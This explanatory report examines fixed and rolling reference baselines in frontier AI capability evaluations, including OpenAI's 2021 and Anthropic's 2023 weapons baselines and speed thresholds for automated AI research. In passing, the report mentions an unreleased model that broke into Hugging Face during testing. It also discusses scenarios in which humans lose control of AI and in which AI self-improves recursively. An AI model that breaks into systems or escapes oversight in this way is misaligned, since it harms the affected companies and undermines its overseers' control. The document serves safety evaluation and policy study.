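# Fixed reference baselines in AI capability evaluation, and whether they miss new kinds of capability

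## What a reference baseline is and what it means to freeze one

A reference baseline is what evaluators compare a new AI model with to judge how dangerous it is. It can be what people could do with the technology of a given date (such as 2023), a set of tools such as internet search, an earlier model, a rival company's model, or human performance on the same task. Baselines matter most in dangerous-capability evaluations, which AI developers, government institutes and independent researchers run on the most advanced general-purpose models, known as frontier models. These evaluations test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, or could act outside human control. Without a comparison, evaluators can't tell whether a model that answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly is alarming or no more useful than a search engine.

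Evaluators set a frozen baseline once and keep it as models advance, whereas they update a rolling baseline as new models or tools appear. Models now do things that no model did a few years ago, so a natural worry about frozen baselines is that evaluators who measure against the world of 2021 or 2023 will miss abilities that nobody had in mind then.

Developers act on these comparisons through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities a company tests for and what it does when they appear. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, first proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), counts thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. The frameworks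 use if-then rules, in which a model that reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold, needs stronger safeguards. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives an example from Meta: "PhD level proficiency in biology", in a scenario where that could help someone develop a biological weapon. Once a model has crossed a threshold, the developer decides whether the safeguards make it acceptable to release the model or train it further. The choice of baseline particularly affects this decision.

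### Why evaluators compare at all

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Absolute risk is the total risk. Marginal risk is the risk with the new model minus the risk at the baseline.

Older industries often work with absolute risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can produce comparable figures for an AI model with any confidence. There are few past incidents to count, so estimates rest on modelling and expert judgement. The harms are also rare and very large, and risk estimation in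 any field is least reliable for such harms. The relevant information is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

A difference is easier to get at, and a toy formula makes the reason clearer. Suppose that malicious people make *a* attempts a year at some kind of attack, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, that a success does harm *h*, and that everything unrelated to AI contributes a background risk *b*. Then

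absolute risk = b + a × p × h

marginal risk = a × h × (p with the new model − p at the baseline)

The background term has dropped out, so nobody needs to estimate it. An experiment can approximate the quantity in brackets by giving one group the model and another the baseline tools, setting both the same task, and comparing how well they do. The result is the model's uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it.

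The formula still multiplies by the number of attempts and the harm per success, and both are still mostly guesses. It also assumes that the model changes neither, though a more helpful model might well attract more attempts. In practice, evaluators measure something close to the bracketed term and treat it as a stand-in for the whole formula. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of capability thresholds, which it says mainly capture the possibility of harm and often neglect outside factors, such as the threat landscape, that affect how much risk there is.

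The same reasoning also appears in work that is not about catastrophes. *MARIA* (2025) covers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often they cannot say how accurate either one is, because the true outcomes arrive late, are too expensive to establish or never become known. The paper proposes assessing the two systems relative to each other instead of trying to compute absolute risk.

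### The kinds of baseline

Williams and colleagues list four baselines for frontier AI: human performance on specific tasks, the state of the world at an earlier date (for example, the models available in 2023), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A human baseline requires recruiting, instructing and scoring people, and Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this work needs more rigour and transparency before comparisons between people and models mean much. For the previous-model baseline, Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

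A baseline tied to a past date is frozen by definition. A baseline tied to a previous model or a competitor's model changes with each release, unless the evaluator keeps using an old one. Human performance is in between. It changes little from year to year when people work unaided, but if they may use any software available to them, it changes as the software does.

A cruder way to classify baselines is by whether they already include modern AI. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, from a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper's example of a pre-AI world is one with only 2023-level technology. That is a loose use of "pre-AI", since ChatGPT was already public by then, and it shows why it is worth checking exactly what was available at the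 date of any baseline.

The word "marginal" also has two uses. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts "static historical standards" with "marginal risk assessments", and so reserves the word for baselines that move. Williams and colleagues use it for a difference from any baseline. The broader usage is more convenient because a rise measured from a 2023 baseline is also a difference, and which baseline to subtract is a separate question from whether that baseline should move.

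Other fields also use rolling baselines. European transport regulation, for example, has a principle called GAMAB (the French initials for "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. AI is unusual in lacking an agreed baseline. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use different baselines and have none in common. The pre-AI and post-AI paper found that developers do not even consistently specify which of the two they mean. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download and run, most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models.

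Freezing a baseline also requires deciding how much of the world to freeze. The Frontier Model Forum objects to static standards partly because real threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. This objection is strong if "2023" means the whole world of 2023, including its terrorists, vaccines and network defences, but much weaker if it means the tools of 2023 used by today's attackers. In the toy formula, the second reading fixes only the baseline *p* and uses current values for *a* and *h*. An evaluator who wants to know what AI has added should prefer the second reading, but if a policy gives only a year, it could mean either.

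### Five models and two baselines

Suppose a developer releases five models in succession, and each adds 2 units of risk. The units could be expected deaths per year or any other quantity that can be summed. The developer's policy requires action, such as stronger safeguards, when a model raises risk by 5 units or more. Let R₀ be the risk before the first model. To compare the rules across all five releases, assume that no safeguards take effect.

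| Model | Total risk | Rise over the previous model (rolling) | Rise over R₀ (frozen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R₀ + 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | R₀ + 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | R₀ + 6 | 2 | 6: action |
| 4 | R₀ + 8 | 2 | 8: action |
| 5 | R₀ + 10 | 2 | 10: action |

No model triggers action when compared with the rolling baseline, even though the total has risen by 10, twice the limit. The Forum calls this kind of growth risk creep. The third model does trigger action when compared with the frozen baseline. The frozen comparison also keeps the main attraction of marginal risk, which is that nobody needs to know R₀.

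The two columns contain the same information. Write R₁ to R₅ for the total risk after each model, and add up the rolling steps:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) + (R₄ − R₃) + (R₅ − R₄) = R₅ − R₀

When the gains between successive models are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total gain from the first model to the last: 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10. A developer with a rolling baseline can therefore work out the gain over a frozen one, provided that it kept the old results. The problem is that the rule compares each step with the limit, but not the running total. Both baselines would detect a 6-unit gain from a single model, and they differ only when growth is gradual.

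Real measurements are noisier than this. If each comparison has an independent error of about 1 unit, the sum of five has an error of about 2.2 (the square root of five), while one direct comparison between the fifth model and the original baseline has an error of 1. The problem is worse if the tests miss any rise below 3 units, because the developer will then truthfully report "no detectable increase" five times and the record won't show the total rise of 10 units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks developers to identify, at a minimum, substantial increases in marginal risk, and takes "substantial" to mean something greater than detectable. That rule is workable if developers compare each model with a fixed baseline, but if they compare it with the latest available model, none of the five steps would count as substantial. The same document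 warns that comparing each model with those already in circulation can become a slippery slope.

### What a model is compared with, and what it is tested on

Evaluators have scores on a list of tests, not the single risk number that the example has used so far. They choose the list separately from the comparator, which is what they compare the results against, and they can freeze either one while the other changes.

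Give some tools and models invented scores out of 100 on four capabilities, and let the evaluation cover only the first two.

| Capability | Tested? | Tools of 2021 | Best model of 2023 | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning laboratory work | yes | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Finding software flaws | yes | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| Persuading people | no | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Coordinating many copies of itself | no | 0 | 0 | 60 |

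The evaluation shows rises of 30 and 25 with 2021 as the baseline, and 15 and 10 with 2023. These results would be the same if the 60 in the last row were a 0, meaning that the new model could not coordinate copies of itself at all. The last row contains the largest change in the table, but it does not affect the result, whatever the baseline date.

The evaluation computes (new score − baseline score) for each capability on its list, so a capability that is off the list cannot affect any of the results. A coverage gap is a capability that matters for risk but that no test in the evaluation measures. Moving the baseline from 2021 to 2023, or to last month, does not close the gap. Adding a test does, and the old baseline still works in that case, because the new model's 60 stands out as plainly against the 0 of 2021 as against the 0 of 2023. The worry about frozen baselines therefore confuses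 a frozen comparator, which if anything makes gradual growth easier to see, with a frozen list of tests, which leaves new kinds of ability unmeasured.

The table may overstate the problem for two reasons. First, abilities tend to rise together, so large gains on the tested rows give some warning about the untested ones. This warning is much less useful when a new ability comes from something other than general improvement, such as a new way of running many copies of a model at once. Second, some tests are broader than others. A trial that measures whether volunteers can complete a whole task with a model's help will register any ability that contributes to the task, including ones nobody thought to name. A list of outcomes therefore has smaller gaps than a list of skills, though it still misses any outcomes that aren't on it.

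*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that developers work from set categories, such as chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and have not established processes for identifying risks outside them. The Frontier Model Forum, speaking for the developers, reports that some companies do look for such risks by studying how people use their models after release or by consulting experts from fields outside the current scope. It also reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI revised the risks they cover in the second versions of their frameworks. The two accounts are compatible, since developers do amend their lists of risks, but amending them occasionally is weaker than searching continually for new ones.

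Gaps matter most when models enter a new capability regime, a range of ability in which they do a kind of task that earlier models could not attempt. Earlier tests have no way to score such a task. If an evaluator notices the task and writes a test for it, the older tools will usually score at or near zero, which causes a separate problem.

### Where a frozen comparator runs out

In the five-model example, the third, fourth and fifth models all cross the limit, as would a sixth that added 40 units. Once every new model exceeds the baseline, the finding "above baseline" no longer distinguishes them. The size of the rise still does, as long as the tests can measure it and somebody reports it. A developer can also set several limits, for instance at 5, 15 and 50 units, each with its own safeguards. Koessler and colleagues describe similar tiered thresholds in other industries, where one level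 of risk triggers a duty to reduce it as far as is practicable and a higher level is unacceptable. Using several limits keeps the frozen starting point and helps distinguish the models above it, but someone has to choose the upper limits before models reach them.

Evaluators often state uplift as a multiple, for example that people with the model succeeded three times as often as people without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the multiple is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. If the baseline is close to zero, the multiple is misleading. Going from a 0.1% success rate to 1% is a tenfold uplift, and going from 0.01% to 1% is a hundredfold uplift, yet the gains are nearly the same, at 0.9 and 0.99 percentage points. An observed zero also doesn't establish that the true success rate is zero. If a baseline group fails in all of 20 independent attempts, its true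 success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If the group with the model has a true success rate of 50%, the real multiple could then be anything from about 3.6 upwards, with no upper limit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend stating a rise in risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage can stand for very different numbers of deaths. Heart attacks kill so many people that a 5% rise would be a disaster, while a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks would hardly register. An absolute rise can also be calculated when the baseline is zero, as it is for risks that AI creates outright. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models and then what they add, but notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. The marginal risk in those scenarios equals the absolute risk,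 so the comparison loses its original appeal and the evaluator again has to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe directly.

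## Fixed dates for weapons risk: OpenAI's 2021 and Anthropic's 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a baseline year into their rules on biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic has used 2023, though its current policy applies that year more narrowly than earlier versions did. Both companies have revised the surrounding text several times, so readers can compare versions to see which parts of such a rule become outdated.

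### OpenAI's wording

OpenAI's baseline had no fixed date at first. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from low to critical. A model was low-risk if it was about as useful as "existing resources (e.g., textbooks, search engines)". It was high-risk if it gave "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a threat. "Existing" could mean existing in December 2023 or on the day of the test. These are now different baselines, since search engines have started putting AI-written answers above their results. A developer that tests against "existing resources" in 2026 is using a rolling baseline, whether or not it meant to.

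The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the 2021 baseline. A model now reaches the High threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", and a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must have robust safeguards before it releases such a model. The year also appears in one of the five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. This criterion requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available as of 2021. The higher Critical threshold has no date. It covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole process of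 making a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI doesn't explain the choice of 2021 beside either use of the year, or in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the five criteria. It probably chose 2021 because that was the last full year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But language models were already available in 2021, since OpenAI had offered access to GPT-3 from 2020. The "net new" criterion explicitly excludes frontier AI, but the High threshold mentions only "tools". An evaluator who read the threshold literally could let the comparison group use GPT-3, though it would probably help them little.

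OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Its second tier of weapons risk repeats the earlier wording exactly, including the 2021 date. The first tier, for models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", has no date, so the two tiers can overlap if read literally. If "publicly available information" now includes capable models that anyone can download, a new model could add very little to it and still add a great deal to the tools of 2021. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

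OpenAI then promised to rewrite the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI had found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking, and an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. These two events prompted the rewrite, and neither concerned the 2021 baseline. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still classified Astra under the Preparedness Framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by then, so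 it is still unclear whether OpenAI will keep the 2021 baseline.

### Anthropic's wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic science or engineering background to obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed the attackers had funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it chose 2023 because it wanted to know how much risk the then-current generations of frontier models were creating. It also acknowledged there that the comparison "is hard to make in practice".

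The assumptions about the attacker matter as well as the baseline year. Someone with a year and a budget can do more with a search engine or a model than someone with a free weekend. OpenAI's threshold assumes unlimited access to 2021 tools but doesn't specify a budget or deadline. Two companies could therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions because they assumed different attackers, even if they used the same baseline year.

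Anthropic has since changed the policy repeatedly. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force in July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons, and both covered only chemical and biological ones.

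The non-novel threshold resembles the one from 2024, but it no longer includes a date or an explicit comparison. Anthropic still asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, which implies a comparison, but doesn't specify with what. Anthropic may have dropped the comparison because it no longer needs one there. It has committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against this kind of misuse, and a developer that keeps its safeguards on permanently doesn't need a baseline to decide when to switch them on.

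The 2023 date remains in the threshold for novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do, from start to finish, what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists (hundreds, in Anthropic's example). The resulting weapon must also be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example "in a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023".

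### What the choice of year changes

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so a 2021 baseline counts any help it gave as risk added by AI, while a 2023 baseline treats that help as part of the background. The baselines also differ in what else they hold fixed. OpenAI's wording fixes tools. Anthropic's 2024 threshold fixed online resources, although its footnote used the much broader phrase "the world in 2023". The 2026 footnote fixes only the AI models and allows everything else to change.

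Suppose, using invented figures, that a team of novices without AI had a 1% chance of succeeding at some harmful task in 2021, a 2% chance in 2023 and a 3% chance today, with the rise due to better ordinary tools and published knowledge. The best AI models of 2023 add 2 percentage points to today's chance, the best model already on the market adds 8, and the new model adds 9. The team therefore has a 12% chance today with the new model.

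| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021, without AI | 1% | 11 points |
| Online resources of 2023, including AI models | 4% | 8 points |
| Today's world with only the AI models of 2023 | 5% | 7 points |
| Today's world with the best model already available | 11% | 1 point |

AI's total contribution today is 9 points (12% minus the 3% that the team could manage without it), and no row of the table gives that figure. The 2021 baseline overstates it by 2 points because the result includes improvements in other tools. The baseline in Anthropic's current footnote understates it by 2 points because that baseline already includes the help that 2023 models gave. If the developer has to act at 5 points, all three frozen baselines lead to action and the rolling one in the last row does not, so in this example the choice between 2021 and 2023 matters much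 less than the choice between a frozen baseline and a rolling one.

The baseline year matters more if the developer reports multiples. The same model gives a twelvefold uplift over the tools of 2021 and a threefold uplift over the online resources of 2023, so readers can learn very little from a multiple without its baseline year.

The figures assume that AI adds the same amount whatever other tools are available, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They also assume that the models of 2023 gave only modest help, for which there is some evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. If that is right, the weaker models of 2023 can't have contributed much to those risks, and the 2021 and 2023 baselines should give similar results. But this is the developer's own judgement,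 and a model that doesn't pose severe risks can still be of some use to an attacker.

### Whether a fixed date is a good idea

The usual argument for a fixed date is that it keeps evaluations consistent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says static standards provide "consistency and clear benchmarks". If evaluators measure results from 2024 and 2026 against the same starting point, they can compare the two and see whether risk has gradually increased.

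A fixed date also stops other companies from moving the baseline, because no later release can change what people could do with the tools of 2021. The Forum warns that irresponsible developers might release risky models and so shift rolling baselines for everyone. In the table above, the 11% in the last row depends on a model that a company has already released. Even if the company had released it without safeguards, it would still have made the new model look nearly harmless.

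The Forum, however, argues that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Constantin reported that the new monitoring OpenAI requires for its most capable training runs adds roughly 20% to the computing they need. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has also complained that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it did not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. But these burdens came from safeguards and pauses that followed security incidents, not from the choice of baseline year.

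The objection is weaker than it looks, because a developer can judge whether a model has crossed a capability threshold against a fixed year and still consider competitors when it chooses safeguards. Anthropic did this in its 2024 policy, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, and OpenAI's 2025 framework also lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without such safeguards. A company that uses a fixed date this way has to acknowledge what its model adds, but doesn't have to bear the whole burden of responding alone.

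The Forum also doubts that developers can sustain a fixed standard without shared rules for the industry. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Its earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever anyone else did. Anthropic gave up that approach in the February 2026 rewrite, and now says that it cannot commit unilaterally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. But the commitment it dropped was about safeguards. Both companies have kept their baseline years, which takes almost no effort. Anthropic still uses 2023 in its footnote, and OpenAI carried 2021 into a second document.

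Shared rules would also make results comparable. At present Anthropic's baseline includes GPT-4 and OpenAI's doesn't. Agreeing on a year should be easier than agreeing on a measure. OpenAI's proposal for common standards, as InfoCom describes it, would rest partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The company's chief scientist concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity scores.

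Evidence for a comparison with a fixed date gets harder to collect each year, because it becomes more difficult to find people who work as they did in 2021 or to reconstruct what a search would have returned in 2023. Anthropic already found the comparison hard in 2024, one year after its baseline. Experiments that attempt it have to use a substitute, such as today's internet without AI models.

The Forum's remaining objection, that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, is correct. In the 2021 row of the table, 2 of the 11 points come from better ordinary tools, an error that makes the developer more cautious than it needs to be. A fixed baseline can also make the measured uplift too small. If suppliers start checking their customers more strictly, novices without AI will do worse than they would have done in 2021, and a baseline that freezes the whole world of 2021 will be too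 high.

Anthropic's current footnote avoids both errors by fixing only the AI models in its baseline and using today's world for everything else. Somebody has to keep the old models running, and the total still omits the help they gave, but this is the best of the existing wordings. OpenAI could take the same approach and keep its earlier year, making its baseline today's world without any AI models released after 2021.

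### Which later capabilities the thresholds cover

Even with a well-chosen baseline date, a threshold applies only to the people and weapons it describes. This limit becomes important as companies move from chatbots, which answer questions, to agents, which use software and other tools to carry out long tasks.

The existing descriptions fit some of what agents can do. An agent that plans laboratory work for a novice who then makes a known weapon has crossed OpenAI's High threshold, as would a chatbot that explained the steps, because the threshold concerns what the novice can achieve. A system that needs no human at all comes under OpenAI's Critical threshold. The 2023 beta already included that case in nearly the same words. It gave no baseline date for it, and hardly needed one, because no tool available in 2021 could do this.

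Help with design is less well covered. The beta rated a model high-risk if it enabled an expert to develop a new threat, even a weak one, which OpenAI said would be an early sign of catastrophic ones. In the 2025 version, the High threshold covers only novices and known threats, and the Critical threshold covers experts only if the new threat is highly dangerous. A model could therefore get steadily better at helping experts with design for some time without crossing either threshold. The change may have been deliberate, since OpenAI limits the framework to harms such as thousands of deaths or serious injuries. But it removed an early warning, and moving the baseline to another year would not restore it.

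Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a similar limit. It covers models that can substitute for a scarce specialist. On a literal reading, it would not cover a model that made each specialist five times as productive, because the team would still need to recruit one. Anthropic's threshold for automated research lists weapons development among the fields in which very fast progress would be dangerous, but the company says that its evaluations for that threshold will, for now, focus on AI research. Much faster weapons research therefore remains untested unless Anthropic's other weapons tests happen to pick it up.

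Anthropic's revisions suggest that descriptions of a threat need updating sooner than baseline dates do. In May 2026 the company revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", and the changelog mentions no change of year. The addition of state programmes in March 2025 likewise concerned who might use a model. This evidence is modest, because the changelog has only one line on the May revision, which could have been prompted by a new capability or by second thoughts about the wording. Anthropic made the distinction explicit in 2024, when it fixed the comparison at 2023 but stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because "predefined tests may miss emerging risks". The same policy required it to argue that it had not left any substantial threat untested.

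A new ability easily meets OpenAI's "net new" criterion for tracking a capability, because people with the tools of 2021 plainly could not have achieved the same result. But OpenAI also requires a tracked capability to be "measurable", so it must be able to build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Those tests usually don't exist yet for a new kind of ability. OpenAI can place such an ability in a separate group of research categories, as it did in 2025 with the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. It then works on threat models and tests for the ability, but sets no High or Critical threshold until it decides to track it.

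## A fixed rate of progress as the baseline for automated AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic assess weapons risks by comparing what people can do with a model to what they could do with older tools. For AI research, they compare how fast AI is improving, or how much researchers get done, to an earlier pace. Both companies worry that AI systems will take over the work of building better AI systems, and that each improvement will speed up the next. New capabilities of every kind could then arrive faster than anyone can test and secure them.

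### The average pace of 2018 to 2024

In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said that a model would cross its AI research threshold if it could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. Halving the computing power needed for a given result counts as much as doubling the hardware. The acceleration would be dramatic enough if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as it would in two at the average rate from early 2018 to early 2024.

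Anthropic built that average from three estimates of annual gains: a 4.2-fold increase in the computing used in training, a further 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms, and a further 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training run.

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35-fold in one year

35 × 35 ≈ 1,200-fold in two years

Anthropic rounded the second figure to about 1,000. The dates made this baseline look more certain than it was, because the factor of 3 was an informal estimate and squaring the yearly rate magnifies any error in it. The threshold should have been about 550-fold if the true factor was 2, and about 2,200-fold if it was 4.

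By May 2025, Anthropic had made accelerating AI research a separate threshold. Models that reached it needed at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing them. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic kept the same dates and asked whether a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

### Doubling the rate and doubling productivity

Readers could take that sentence to mean doubling either the pace at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic explained that it meant the pace. It also replaced the dated period with the rate of progress it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D" (research and development). The new wording also required that much of the doubling plausibly came from automation rather than from causes such as more staff or more computing.

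A footnote gives an example in which computing normally grows 3-fold in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double that rate, two years' growth happens in one year. Because growth compounds, effective compute then grows 9 × 9 = 81-fold in that year.

Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less. In the example, computing grows 3-fold because the company obtains more chips, and more productive researchers don't change that. If their extra productivity doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, efficiency rises 9-fold instead of 3-fold, and the total is 3 × 9 = 27-fold, or one and a half times the normal rate of progress. To reach 81-fold with the same hardware, efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, three times its normal rate. The 27-fold total may itself be optimistic, since researchers have to test their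 ideas in experiments that compete for limited computing, and the easiest improvements tend to come first.

### The July revision

In July 2026 Anthropic added a requirement that progress also be double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. The three-generation minimum applies to the earlier rate, so one unusually large jump between models does not raise the threshold.

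A hypothetical example shows what changed. Suppose effective compute grew 9-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, and also grew 9-fold a year in the fastest extended period without AI contributions. Suppose also that growth would now have slowed to 3-fold a year without help from AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold.

| Wording | Normal rate | Growth needed | Crossed at 9-fold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 to February 2026 | 9-fold (average of 2018 to 2024) | 81-fold | no |
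| April 2026 | 3-fold (expected without AI) | 9-fold | yes |
| July 2026 | 3-fold and 9-fold (expected and fastest observed) | 81-fold | no |

Anthropic made the July change to exclude this case. It wants to detect the onset of runaway improvement, and if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, the trend may well continue rather than accelerate. This is a reasonable aim, but in the example AI would be responsible for a large part of the progress, and the pace could jump if the cause of the slowdown went away. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which assessed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, noted that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, and that this could also contribute to the threat.

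The timing also looks suspicious, because the new wording took effect on 8 July, a week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's next Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, though he objects more generally to companies changing a rule when a model is about to test it. The April wording would probably have given the same result, because Anthropic, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

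### OpenAI's comparisons with 2024

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement, and both refer to 2024. A model reaches the High level if its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". This level concerns the help researchers receive, so a model could reach it without any measurable change in the pace of progress.

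OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". A model can meet it through either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is "causing a generational model improvement", such as the step from o1 to o3, "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", and doing so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024.

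OpenAI's threshold of five times the old speed is far higher than Anthropic's doubling. In the 9-fold example, it would mean 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, growth in a year, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations rather than effective compute. OpenAI's response is also harsher. It would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, whereas its High threshold requires only stronger security controls.

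Some evidence suggests that 2024 was a sensible year to choose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers produced code at a constant rate from 2021 to 2024, and that the rate began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it. If OpenAI's experience was similar, 2024 was the last year in which AI contributed little. But the baseline for High is tied to particular researchers, and one who joined in 2026 has no 2024 output at OpenAI to compare with.

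### Weak points of a speed threshold

Progress can accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research, and Anthropic's 2024 measure did not exclude them. Extra spending on chips alone could in principle have pushed progress past the threshold, but this was unlikely. With algorithms and later improvements advancing at their usual rates (2.8 × 3 = 8.4), computing would have had to grow about 120-fold in a year for the product to reach 1,000. More computing combined with an important new training method was a more plausible cause of a false alarm.

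The attribution clause of April 2026 addresses that problem but relies heavily on the developer's judgement. Thezvi recounts that Anthropic's Mythos models came out several months ahead of the company's capability trend, and that the company concluded AI had not caused the jump. The company may be right, but few outsiders have the records needed to check its conclusion.

Estimating the pace of progress without AI is harder still. An experimenter can give volunteers a search engine and no model, but a company can't run a second copy of itself for a year without AI. It can have some researchers do selected tasks unaided, but this measures productivity on those tasks, not the speed of the company's research as a whole. The fastest observed rate comes from past records and stays fixed, whereas Anthropic must keep revising its estimate of the expected rate, with less and less recent experience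 of working without AI to base it on.

It is also unclear when the period without AI contributions ended. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation. By that definition, code suggestions in 2024 qualify if they saved any time. Some observers consider such tools a mundane extension of existing software and would date the end of the period later. Anthropic's word "significant" allows either date. A later date could include years that AI had already sped up in the baseline, which would raise the threshold for every later model.

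A fixed baseline can also be slow to reveal an acceleration. In the 9-fold example, three months at the doubled rate bring 3-fold growth instead of about 1.7-fold, and one unusually good model could produce the same gap. OpenAI's lagging indicator can be confirmed only after "several months." If that means three, a company releasing a new generation every four weeks would release about three generations before confirmation, as many as would have taken over a year at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's leading indicator is meant to give earlier notice, and Anthropic may act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. Such a forecast needs good early evidence, and METR asked Anthropic for more of it, including staff surveys with larger samples and more detailed answer options.

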